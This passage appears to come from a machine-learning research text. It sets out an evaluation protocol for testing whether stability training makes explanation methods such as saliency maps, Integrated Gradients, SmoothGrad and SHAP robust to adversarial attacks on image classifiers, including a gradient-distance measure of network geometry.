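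2. Match the accuracy. If stability training lowers it, include a normal network that reaches the same lower accuracy, for example by ending its training early. Kiourti and colleagues compare well-trained and badly trained networks, arguing that stability scores can reflect a network's training rather than the explainer. Report the results on images that all the networks classify correctly, and record how far each attack changes the class scores.

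3. Run each explainer several times on unchanged images to measure its own noise. Also measure the distance between the maps of different images, and between the stability-trained and normal networks' maps of the same image. These figures show whether the maps have kept their content.

4. Attack every explainer directly. Adjust the number of steps, the step size and the softplus $\beta$ separately for each network, and continue until more steps no longer help. Hahnemann and colleagues tuned their attacks anew for each of 435 trained networks, which accounted for most of the computation in their evaluation. For explainers that use random samples, average the attack's gradients over many draws, as Athalye and colleagues do for randomised defences.

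5. Attack the maps without gradients as well, and add random noise and perturbations computed on the other networks. For each image, keep the largest movement that any of these methods finds. A failed gradient-free search on its own is weak evidence, because it can easily miss a rare direction among thousands of pixels.

6. Explain the difference between the top two logits as well as the top logit alone, and measure similarity in several ways, including cosine distance and a windowed score. Compute the chance level for each measure from the maps of unrelated images.

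7. Measure the geometry separately. The size of the Hessian has no upper bound in a ReLU network, as *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes, so it is better to compare gradients a fixed distance $r$ apart:

$$R(r) = \mathbb{E}_{x,u}\,\frac{\|\nabla f(x+ru) - \nabla f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|},$$

where $f$ is the difference between the top two logits and $u$ is a direction of length 1. Use random directions as well as those the attacks found. Compute $R$ around the images, along the lines from the baseline and in SmoothGrad's noise cloud. At the masked inputs, measure how much the output changes when the original image shifts slightly, since SHAP depends on outputs there.

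For saliency maps, $R$ is almost the same quantity as the movement of the map, so it adds little, but it is more useful for the other explainers. If IG became stable while $R$ stayed the same along the whole line from the baseline to the input, and a stronger attack then moved the map, masking would be the best explanation. If $R$ fell along that line but the outputs at masked inputs changed as much as before, an unstable SHAP map would show only that the smoothing had not reached the masked inputs.

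Researchers should choose the training settings on different images from those in the final test, and not by the stability of the trained explainer alone. Otherwise the selection favours that explainer, as it may have done in the experiments of Chen and colleagues.
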